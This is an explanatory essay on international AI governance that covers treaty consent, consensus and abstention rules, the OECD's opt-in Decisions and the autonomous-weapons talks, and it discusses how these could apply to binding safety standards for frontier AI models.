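# Consensus rules with opt-in binding commitments in international AI governance

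## How states come to be bound by an international body

An international organisation can adopt a rule that only some of its members have to obey. Suppose the forty member states of such a body negotiate a safety standard for the most advanced AI models. Thirty accept it, eight abstain and two object. Which of the forty does the standard bind?

Suppose thirty of an international body's forty members support a standard and two object. Which members the standard binds depends on the body's rules. If the body works by consensus, so that a text passes only when no member formally objects, the two objectors block the standard and it binds nobody. If the body's founding treaty lets a majority decide for everyone, the standard may bind all forty. A middle arrangement, best known from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies),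 lets members abstain without blocking a text. If the two objectors agree to abstain, the standard passes and binds the thirty supporters but not the other ten members.

An opt-in commitment binds a state only after that state accepts it, and the states that accept it are called adopters. In AI governance, this lets willing governments proceed without waiting for reluctant ones, but the governments whose acceptance matters most can stay out. Whether this design can produce binding safety standards for frontier models, or only recommendations and voluntary codes, depends first on how a state becomes bound by an international obligation.

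### Consent, and the steps by which states give it

No world legislature can impose laws on states, so with few exceptions a state has a duty under international law only if it has agreed to it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the rules for giving this consent and keeping to it. Under article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, which article 35 requires to be express and in writing. If the thirty willing states in the example conclude a treaty, the other ten owe nothing under it, however many more states join.

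One exception is custom, a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become custom and so bind states that never joined the treaty. Even a text without legal force can become custom. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary of treaty terms, gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as an example. A few peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, also bind states whatever they agree among themselves. Safety rules for frontier models are too new to have become custom or peremptory norms, so they can bind only states that consent to them.

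States consent to a treaty in steps, and people often mistake an early step for the last one. Adoption only fixes the wording. By default, it requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text, but an international conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If 30 of 40 states voted for a text, two voted against it and eight abstained, the text would be adopted even if the abstainers counted as voting, but no state would yet have any obligations under it.

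The next step is signature, which binds a state by itself if the treaty provides for that, as many routine two-party agreements do. Large treaties usually require ratification as well, so signing one shows only that the state is willing to proceed toward ratification. Before ratifying, the signatory must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

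By ratifying a treaty, a state tells the others that it consents to be bound. According to the United Nations guide, the interval after signature gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws that the treaty requires. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose. States that join the same treaty may therefore have different obligations.

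Even then the duty does not begin until the treaty enters into force, which for most multilateral treaties requires a set number of ratifications. If the forty-state standard required thirty-five, the thirty adopters would have consented to it but would not yet have a duty to perform it. The wait can be long. Negotiators finished the Vienna Convention in May 1969 and Britain deposited its ratification in June 1971, but the convention entered into force only in January 1980. Some treaties also require that particular kinds of state be among the first to ratify. If an AI treaty required this of the United States and China, it would be worth much more when it entered into force, but either country could prevent it from doing so.

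Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and under article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot use domestic law to justify a failure to do so. This matters for AI because treaties bind governments rather than the private companies that build the models. A government that accepts a testing rule but fails to get a testing law through its parliament has broken the treaty. It may be able to withdraw instead, as many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. If a treaty has no such clause, article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

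### Treaties, decisions, recommendations and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. States may call it a convention, protocol, charter or agreement, but the legal effect is normally the same.

An organisation's decisions can bind its members because they gave part of their consent in advance, when they joined. States that ratified the United Nations Charter, for instance, agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind a country that had no vote on it. Few organisations have this much power. At the OECD, a Decision legally binds all members except those that abstain when the Council adopts it.

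A recommendation has no legal force. The OECD treats its Recommendations as political commitments and expects adhering states to do their best to carry them out. A declaration usually sets out general principles or long-term aims. At the OECD, the listed adherents, rather than an organ of the organisation, adopt it, commonly at a ministerial meeting. But the title "declaration" is weak evidence of whether a text is binding. The United Nations guide gives the Rio Declaration of 1992 as an example of a text that states chose not to make binding, and the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong as an example of a treaty. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, which, according to the guide, can be hard to establish.

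Recommendations and most declarations are soft law, meaning that they state expectations without creating legal duties. Governments like soft law for practical reasons. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on technology governance, observes that non-binding texts are quicker to adopt, easier to adapt and better at drawing in participants, partly because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. Companies and civil society groups often help write these texts, but Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that states keep the deciding role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out soft-law commitments on AI. Choosing soft law therefore does not bypass an unwilling government.

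Whether a rule is binding is separate from whether it is enforceable, so a binding rule can be weak and a non-binding one strong. A rule is binding if it creates a duty under international law, so that a breach is a legal wrong. It is enforceable if there are ways to detect a breach and impose consequences for it, whether or not the duty is a legal one.

The Hong Kong treaty is binding but has gone largely unenforced. In 2021 the British government declared that China was in continuing breach of it. China rejected the charge and did not change its policy. The treaty has no provision for a court to settle such disputes. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, by contrast, are not legally binding, but companies can face consequences for ignoring them. Governments that adhere to the guidelines maintain offices that hear complaints. In 2015 the Canadian office reported that a mining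 company, China Gold International Resources, had not answered its offer to mediate over a mine in Tibet. The office imposed a modest but real penalty by announcing that Canada would count this against the company if it later applied for enhanced diplomatic support or export finance.

### What a safety standard for frontier models might contain

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, analyse a contract and plan a laboratory procedure, so its dangers are as varied as its uses. The most capable level rises quickly. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, and stronger models have followed.

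A threshold that negotiators write into a treaty will soon be out of date, and under article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally does not bind existing parties that decline it. After a few updates, different parties could be bound by different standards. Negotiators can avoid this by giving some body the power to revise the technical parts, but then states must consent in advance to rules they have not seen.

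Bills before the United States Congress are currently the most concrete drafts of what binding commitments could contain, though none is law. Most focus on testing before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release and leave the testing to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standard. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would require a risk assessment even earlier, before training begins, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls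 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A standard would probably also cover security, above all protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a test passed before release then gives little protection.

Lawmakers have gone furthest on incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws built on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners, gives these dates and notes that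 the federal government has so far preferred voluntary safeguards.

The most intrusive element is the power to order a halt. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build shutdown capabilities into their most advanced systems and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or termination. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, though Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would not take effect for eighteen months. It would also permit limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

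Some of these elements are much harder for a state to accept internationally than others. Passing on incident reports is a minor commitment, but letting an international standard determine when a national champion must stop work affects security and industrial policy, and a government is likely to want to know which other states have made the same commitment.

### Why a few states matter so much

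Very few countries have a frontier developer within their jurisdiction. These frontier states are at present chiefly the United States and China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Britain has a partial claim to being a frontier state, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both Britain and the United States. Dozens of Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, make competitive models. Many publish their weights, and an order to halt cannot recover copies already downloaded.

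The United States leads China in AI, by a margin that depends on the measure. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap may reach nine months in late 2026. Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to it because American companies often hold back their strongest models before release, while Chinese companies tend to publish quickly.

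In the forty-state example, which thirty states accepted the standard matters more than the number. If the two objectors are the United States and China, a standard that binds all the others applies to almost no frontier developer in its home country. The adopters could still apply it to models that foreign companies offer in their markets, which gives them some leverage over sales but none over what a company trains and uses internally. An agreement between the two objectors alone would cover nearly all frontier developers.

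The United States and China also watch each other. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and Qian starts from this view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian finds that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and argues that the obstacle is anxiety more than any measured gap. If so, better measurements of the lead alone will not make the United States willing to accept a standard that China has declined.

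ChinaTalk disputes the premise that American restraint needs Chinese agreement. It attributes much of China's progress to following American companies closely, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power alone should give a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the lead might hold. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and the argument is weaker for limits on computing power or research, which ChinaTalk expects to shrink the lead.

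## Consensus, unanimity and the right to abstain

The decision rule of any international body determines which votes defeat a proposal and whom an adopted proposal binds. Under strict unanimity, any state can defeat a proposal by objecting, so no state has to obey a rule it opposed. Under other rules, whether a state can block a proposal and whether the proposal binds it are separate questions.

### What defeats a proposal, and whom it binds

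Under a strict unanimity rule, every member entitled to vote must vote yes, so an abstention defeats a proposal. A looser rule requires only that the votes cast agree. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, uses the looser rule for sensitive subjects. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity*, one vote against defeats a proposal and no vote can take place if a member is absent, but members may abstain without blocking. If the proposal passes, it still binds a member who made an ordinary abstention.

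In a consensus process there is no vote, and the chair only asks whether anyone objects. *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Cold War talks that led to today's Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), gives a widely used definition. It defines consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative and submitted by him" as an obstacle to the decision. A minister can therefore attack a text in a speech and still let it through, as long as the minister does not present the attack as an obstacle to the decision.

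The Helsinki rules also let a state register a formal reservation. A reservation to a treaty can change a state's obligations, but one registered at the OSCE does not. In *The Consensus Rule* (2020), a briefing for the US Helsinki Commission, Schlager explains that such statements only record how a state interprets the decision, and that each commitment applies equally to all participating states. States that joined later also had to accept every earlier commitment. OSCE commitments are political rather than legal, but a reluctant government must still either block a text or accept all of it.

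United Nations practice on consensus has become looser. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes states that let a text pass and then "dissociate" themselves from all or part of it. In July 2025 the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a report on the security of information technology because the report mentioned gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Russia went further over a set of guidelines on managing ammunition, announcing that it had no political or legal obligations under them and would not comply. The working group's procedural report then recorded that the group had adopted its outcome "without a vote" rather than "by consensus". Dissociation resembles abstention without veto, but both of these texts were soft law, so dissociating from them had few consequences and removed no legal duty.

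Some bodies add a fallback vote. At the conferences that review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, if all efforts at consensus fail, the president can wait 48 hours and then call a vote. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the states present and voting support it and those supporters are also a majority of all the states taking part. By early 2026 no review conference had used this power to adopt a decision, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without a substantive outcome. The parties mostly believe that a document adopted over objections would be politically weak.

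The option of voting can affect negotiations even when no vote is held. Payton, a political scientist, argues that states seeking consensus negotiate in "the shadow of the vote". An objector that expects to lose a vote can demand less in return for its agreement. Whether a proposal passes can also depend on how the rules treat abstentions. Draft rules from the United Nations (2025) for the parties to a new treaty on marine biodiversity treat abstainers as not voting, which is a common rule. If twenty of forty states vote yes, nine vote no and eleven abstain, the proposal has 69 per cent of the votes and clears a two-thirds threshold, although only half the members support it.

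When consensus fails, a treaty's supporters can sometimes put it to a vote in another forum. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a 2013 conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But winning a vote does not ensure that the states that matter most take part. In 2017 a conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, although no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

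Consensus minus one removes the veto of a single state. In January 1992 the members of what became the OSCE agreed that they could make political declarations or take other political steps without the consent of a state that had committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. These actions could apply only outside that state's territory. The members have used this power once, in 1992, to suspend Yugoslavia from decision-making. Schlager observes that a state facing such a measure can usually find at least one ally, which is enough to block it.

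The European Union's rule for foreign and security policy goes furthest in protecting a reluctant member. Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, a member can abstain and add a formal declaration, which is known as constructive abstention. It then does not have to apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the Union and must not act against it. The decision fails if the states making such declarations both amount to at least a third of the members (nine of 27) and contain at least a third of the Union's population. Any single member can also defeat a decision by voting no.

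| Rule | What defeats a proposal | Whom an adopted proposal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of all members | Any vote against, abstention or absence | All members |
| Unanimity of members voting | Any vote against | All members, including abstainers |
| Consensus | One formal objection | All members at the OSCE; elsewhere it depends on the body and the text |
| Consensus with a two-thirds fallback | Votes against from more than a third of those voting, after consensus fails | Outvoted members too, unless the text is a treaty that each state must ratify |
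| Consensus minus one | An objection from any state except the accused | The accused state cannot block measures against it, but they apply only outside its territory |
| Constructive abstention in the EU | Any vote against, or declared abstentions that reach both one-third limits | All members except those that abstain with a declaration |

The OECD applies a similar idea to its Decisions.

### The cost of agreement and the risk of being outvoted

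The standard explanation for why states would choose a rule that lets one of them block all the others comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In a body of N members where a proposal needs k votes to pass, raising k increases the decision cost, D(k). Agreement becomes slower and harder because supporters must win over more members, and each can hold out for a concession. Raising k also reduces E(k), the loss each member can expect from decisions that hurt it. The best rule is the k that minimizes D(k) + E(k). At k = N, no member can be outvoted, so E is zero, but D is at its highest.

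In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) apply this reasoning to states and call the second cost "exploitation". They predict that groups whose members have similar interests will require fewer votes to decide, because a state outvoted by like-minded partners loses little. By the same logic, a body that included both the United States and China and could bind their AI companies would probably require near-unanimity.

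If members have a right to abstain, a decision binds only those that accept it. A majority then cannot impose duties on a minority, so E(k) is smaller at every value of k, and a simple majority would appear to give the lowest sum. The remaining reason for a veto is that a state can be harmed by commitments that only other states have made. If thirty countries refuse to buy untested AI models, a company in a thirty-first loses customers even though its own government has made no such commitment.

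Evidence on which voting rules states choose comes mainly from Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015), which coded the rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations along with their subject areas and founding members. It sorted the rules into unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, gives the shares as roughly 35 per cent unanimity, 45 per cent majority and 20 per cent weighted. Blake and Payton found unanimity more often in small organisations and in those concerned with security. Whether the founding members were democracies made no significant difference.

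The security result fits the theory, since losing a vote on weapons can harm a state more than losing one on postal rates. But it is a correlation, and the categories are coarse. Each organisation gets one label, although many use different rules for different subjects, and consensus has no category of its own. A written rule may also be a poor guide to daily practice. The executive board of the International Monetary Fund, for example, has weighted voting but seldom uses it, preferring to seek consensus.

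The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved to majority voting while political bodies kept unanimity, which offers some encouragement for technical standards. Forethought attributes this to the unions' narrow powers and to the experts who staffed them, who accepted losing a vote more readily than diplomats did. A body that only set measurement methods for AI tests might also adopt majority voting, but it is hard to imagine that a body with the power to stop a training run would.

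To find out whether consensus makes organisations less effective, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed people who work at international organisations and compared their opinions with the organisations' features. According to Forethought's summary, respondents saw less problem-solving in organisations with consensus rules, and more in regional organisations and those with autonomous secretariats. Deliberative diplomatic practices were associated with higher ratings for both problem-solving and legitimacy. Consensus rules do not appear among the features associated with greater legitimacy, although some diplomats defend them on that ground.

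The survey measured respondents' opinions, not the number of problems solved. States may also choose consensus for their hardest subjects, in which case respondents would report little progress under any rule. Blake and Payton's finding on security organisations makes that explanation plausible. The survey therefore does not establish that a body could double its output by changing its voting rule.

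According to an analysis of European foreign policy published by the World Economic Forum (2015), consensus is a poor way to pool what members know, and so is unanimity unless it allows constructive abstention. Information is scattered among governments and sometimes classified, and conflicts of interest make it hard for them to share it convincingly. However, states probably comply more readily with rules that all of them accepted. This matters a good deal in areas such as frontier models, where a few governments must do most of the complying.

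### Why an objector would abstain when it could block

Under consensus with a right to abstain, a state that objects to a commitment can abstain and let the others bind themselves, or block and leave everyone unbound. It takes on no obligations either way, so its choice depends on how the harm it would suffer from the other states' commitments, *h*, compares with the harm it would suffer from blocking them, *p*. The harm from blocking includes the supporters' resentment and the favours they withhold in other negotiations. The state abstains if *h* < *p* and blocks if *h* > *p*.

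Suppose a standard among thirty states would do 1 unit of harm to an outside state with a modest AI industry that sells mostly at home. If blocking the standard would do that state 2 units of harm, it abstains. A frontier state whose largest AI company earns much of its revenue in those thirty countries might suffer 4 units of harm from the standard and the same 2 from blocking, so it blocks the standard even though it would never have been bound by it.

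The right to abstain can matter in the first case. Suppose that complying with the standard would add 3 to the small state's loss. If adoption bound every state, the small state would lose 4 in total, so it would block the text and lose 2 instead. Because it can abstain, it loses only 1 and lets the text pass. The right therefore removes the reason to block for states that object to their own obligations, but states that object to other states' obligations can still use the veto.

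The burden of blocking on each state also depends on who else objects. Three states that would each suffer harm of 1 have no reason to block alone if the burden is 2, but if they can share it equally, each bears about 0.67 and blocking becomes worthwhile. In practice, the split may be very unequal. Ebo and Prizeman note that under consensus, states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks it, which makes a widely shared objection look isolated. The hidden objectors then get the result they want without bearing any of the burden.

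Supporters can make a block less useful if they are able to conclude the same agreement elsewhere. If they would do so with probability *q*, blocking saves the objector only (1 − *q*)*h* on average. When the harm *h* is 4 and the objector loses 2 by blocking, a block stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds one half. Supporters therefore have a reason to prepare an alternative forum before they need one.

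Supporters can also weaken the text. If the original standard would cause the frontier state harm of 4, they can remove provisions until the harm falls below 2, and the state will then let the rest pass. The text will be recorded as adopted by consensus, with no veto. Often there is no text at all. At the OSCE, according to Schlager, the chair may shelve an important decision merely because one state threatens to deny consensus. Counting formal objections will therefore understate how much the veto affects what a body adopts.

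Nobody can measure *h* or *p* directly, so the numbers only make the reasoning explicit. The calculation does predict that some states will block commitments they could simply have declined. The talks on autonomous weapons provide a way to check this prediction.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, finds and attacks targets without a human operator approving each attack. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), usually called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention is a framework, and separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. It has 128 parties, according to United Nations records.

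Each protocol is an opt-in commitment. A state joining the convention must accept at least two protocols, but article 4 lets it choose which. The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons has 109 parties, according to a United Nations treaty list, so some members of the convention have never accepted that ban. Under article 7, when one party to a conflict is not bound by a protocol, those that are bound must still apply it among themselves. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would work the same way. Russia or the United States could allow its adoption without joining it, and would then have no obligations under it.

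The parties decide by consensus, though more by habit than by law. Elvira Rosert, in IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), traces the practice to article 8, which requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) simply refer back to article 8. According to a United Nations document from an earlier review conference, the parties had always decided by consensus and never by vote. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the failure to agree in 1980 created no rule for the future and that the parties were free to choose another procedure. Rosert recommended a two-thirds vote as a fallback, but the parties have not adopted one.

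Under this practice, objectors have blocked proposals far more often than they have abstained. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that repeatedly used consensus to stop proposals for negotiating a binding instrument. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which can vote, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Of the four states, only Russia voted against it, joined by Belarus and North Korea. The cases are not strictly comparable, because the resolution only mandated a meeting, but the difference is what one would expect if some objectors prefer to let another state take the blame for blocking.

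In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. More than 70, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that a group of governmental experts was drafting. The parties had given the group a cautious mandate to formulate some elements of an instrument "by consensus", without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The experts did so and, according to United Nations transcripts, adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In October, 163 states supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

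The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

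The compromise gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's president explained that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on another. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", while other reports give it as "elaborate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding treaty remained possible. For the supporters, the compromise still went further than the old mandate, which had asked only for elements of an instrument, but the objectors had avoided any promise to negotiate binding rules.

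The calculation predicts this outcome when supporters weaken a text to avoid a block. No protocol could impose legal duties on the objectors without their consent, but a protocol among other states could still hurt them indirectly. Allies that joined it might refuse to take part in operations with autonomous weapons, and a state that used such weapons would face condemnation from a large group of treaty members. According to the Los Angeles Times, Russia, the United States and other leading developers want more freedom to build these weapons. A widely accepted ban would make that harder even for a state outside it.

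The harm may also be small, and a state may block a proposal because it faces few consequences for doing so. There is good evidence for this. In 2021, a block defeated an Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations on another class of weapon, incendiaries (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted the participation of observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how the whole annual meeting then had to proceed informally. A consultation can do an objector very little harm, so a state that blocks one must expect very few consequences. Both explanations lead to the same practical result but call for different remedies. Supporters can try to increase the consequences of blocking if these are small, but they may have to change what they are asking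 for if the harm is large.

The convention has still produced useful results under consensus. Its members agreed to ban blinding lasers, and Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with keeping militarily important states in the talks, including some that doubt the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. The results were poorer when military interests were stronger. Rosert judges the 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions to be weak because it makes the countries where the munitions lie responsible for clearing them, rather than the forces that used them.

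Supporters who lose patience can turn to article 8, under which any party can propose a protocol and the UN must convene a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. Sixty-six parties are already willing to negotiate from the experts' text, though some may still be unwilling to force a conference on Russia and the United States. A majority can therefore start negotiations, but the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which would revive the old argument about consensus.

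States can instead leave and negotiate their own treaty, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did after the convention's members failed to agree. They concluded those treaties in 1997 and 2008. The mine conference allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible, and the UNODA rules for meetings under the cluster munitions treaty allow one if every effort to reach general agreement fails. States that stayed out could not veto either ban, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

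## The OECD rule: decisions that bind only members that do not abstain

OECD members that want to bind one another can do so within the organisation, as long as no other member objects. The governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had to go outside the weapons convention to do this. The OECD's rule is set out in three short paragraphs of its founding treaty.

### From a committee's draft to a binding duty

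Article 5 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows the organisation to take decisions, which bind all members "except as otherwise provided", to make recommendations, and to conclude agreements with members, other states and international organisations. Under article 7, every act comes from the Council, which includes all members. Each member has one vote.

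Much of the bargaining over a Decision is finished before the Council takes up the text. The OECD has more than 300 committees, expert groups and working groups, which bring together specialists from national ministries and elsewhere. A committee usually drafts the Decision, and the Executive Committee, on which all members also sit, prepares it for the Council. Under the *Résolutions du Conseil sur la gouvernance de l'Organisation* (2015), a collection of the OECD's governance rules, if the Executive Committee has reached consensus, its chair should normally send the draft up as an "a" item, which the Council adopts without debate. A draft that still divides the members can go up as a "b" item for discussion.

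Article 6 requires "mutual agreement of all the Members". A Council resolution of December 2014 defines mutual agreement, or consensus, as the absence of opposition from members, and uses "unanimity" only when every member agrees.

A member's abstention does not invalidate a Decision, which is then "applicable to the other Members but not to the abstaining Member". Suppose 34 of the 38 members support a draft, one stays silent and three abstain. The Decision passes and applies to the 35 members that did not abstain.

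Admitting a new member works differently, because a country cannot join the OECD for some members and not for others. Article 16 requires the decision to be unanimous. The Council may unanimously permit abstention in a particular case, but the admission then applies to every member, including those that abstained.

Under article 6, a Decision adopted by the Council binds a member only once that member has complied with its own constitutional procedures. In some countries ministers can accept such an obligation by themselves, and in others parliament has to approve it. The Convention sets no deadline for this, so a government could in principle let a Decision pass and stay unbound for years because its parliament never voted on it.

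Members that are ready may agree to apply the Decision provisionally to themselves without waiting for the rest. If five of the 35 members in the example still needed a parliamentary vote, the other 30 could start at once. They would have to agree to this separately, because adopting the Decision does not automatically make it apply provisionally.

### A qualified kind of opting in

OECD Decisions are opt-in commitments only in a loose sense. A Decision covers any member that neither objects nor abstains, so a government has to act to stay out. At adoption, the rule works like an opt-out with a very short deadline. The constitutional step brings it closer to a real opt-in for members whose parliaments must approve the Decision, but adds little protection for members whose ministers can accept it alone.

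Silence matters even more under the OECD's written procedure. Delegations have seven days to react to a proposal, and the decision becomes final if none of them interrupts the process, even if a delegation simply overlooked the deadline. If one does interrupt, the proposal goes back to the same body at the stage it had reached. The governance rules encourage wider use of this procedure for urgent matters and for proposals that already have broad support.

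The Convention provides for members that abstain, but not for a member that misses the meeting or reserves its position while its government decides. Rule 20 of the OECD's Rules of Procedure treats these cases separately. The Convention's wording alone does not make clear whether either counts as an abstention, so a government that wants to be sure of staying outside a Decision should abstain openly.

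Withdrawing from a Decision after adoption is harder than abstaining from it. The Convention has no procedure for withdrawing from a single Decision, although a Decision may include one. Article 17 lets a member leave the whole organisation on twelve months' notice. A member that wants to stay in the OECD but drop the obligation must persuade the others to revise the Decision, and any of them can block the change. A government with doubts about a text therefore has far more leverage before adoption than after.

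The abstention provision also covers Recommendations, but it matters less there because a Recommendation creates no legal duty. Under Rule 18 of the Rules of Procedure, members carry out a Recommendation if they consider it opportune. A member that abstains is mainly telling the others not to expect it to do much to implement the Recommendation.

### Where a majority can decide

Article 6 also lets the members agree unanimously to use a different voting rule in "special cases", and they have done so. The resolution of December 2014 replaced the voting provisions in the 2013 edition of the OECD's rules and sorted everything the Council decides into three categories.

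| Category | Main contents | What it takes to decide, with 38 members |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Decisions and Recommendations; admission of members; the size of the budget; the Rules of Procedure | No member opposes; for a few matters, such as admission, every member must agree |
| Special | Creating, keeping or closing committees; staff and financial rules; the work programme within an agreed budget | 23 members in favour, unless at least three members that together pay 25 per cent or more of the main budget oppose |
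| Ordinary | Everything else | Fewer than six members object, and no member invokes a safeguard for a very important interest |

A qualified majority can therefore set up a committee on a new subject and write its mandate, but it cannot adopt the Decision the committee drafts. Moving binding Decisions into the special category would require unanimity, so any member that feared being outvoted could block the move.

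Majority voting is a last resort even where the rules allow it. The chair must first try to reach mutual agreement, if possible within two sessions, and then allow a short period for reflection before calling a vote. In ordinary cases, a single member can restore the consensus requirement if a draft endangers one of its very important interests. It does this by asking in writing for a special meeting, at which the Council either decides by mutual agreement or sends the matter back to a committee. When the Council adopted these rules, it acknowledged that members had not actively used the existing alternatives to consensus.

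The resolution called for a review in 2019, and the system appears to have remained in place after it. The OECD (2022) still referred to the same rules in a Council resolution on partnerships, and the OECD's *Internal Rules and Regulations*, an undated web page, lists them as its rules on decision-making. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026) describes five years of changes to pensions, recruitment, budgeting and office space. It lists better working methods for the Council, such as earlier delivery of documents, but no change in how the Council votes.

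### Few Decisions and many Recommendations

In an annual update for ministers, the OECD (2025) counted about 500 legal instruments since its creation, 270 of which were in force in June 2025. The vast majority are not binding. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the Council adopted or updated fifteen instruments: nine Recommendations, four Decisions, one Declaration and one arrangement on export credits.

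All four Decisions revised existing ones on seed certification, fruit and vegetable standards, tractor testing, and shipments of waste for recovery. The five new texts were four Recommendations and the Declaration. Committees were working on nine more instruments at the time. Eight were Recommendations, and the ninth, which merged older texts on chemical assessment, was a Decision-Recommendation, which has a binding part and a non-binding part. In June 2026 the OECD (2026) announced another new Recommendation, on quantum technologies.

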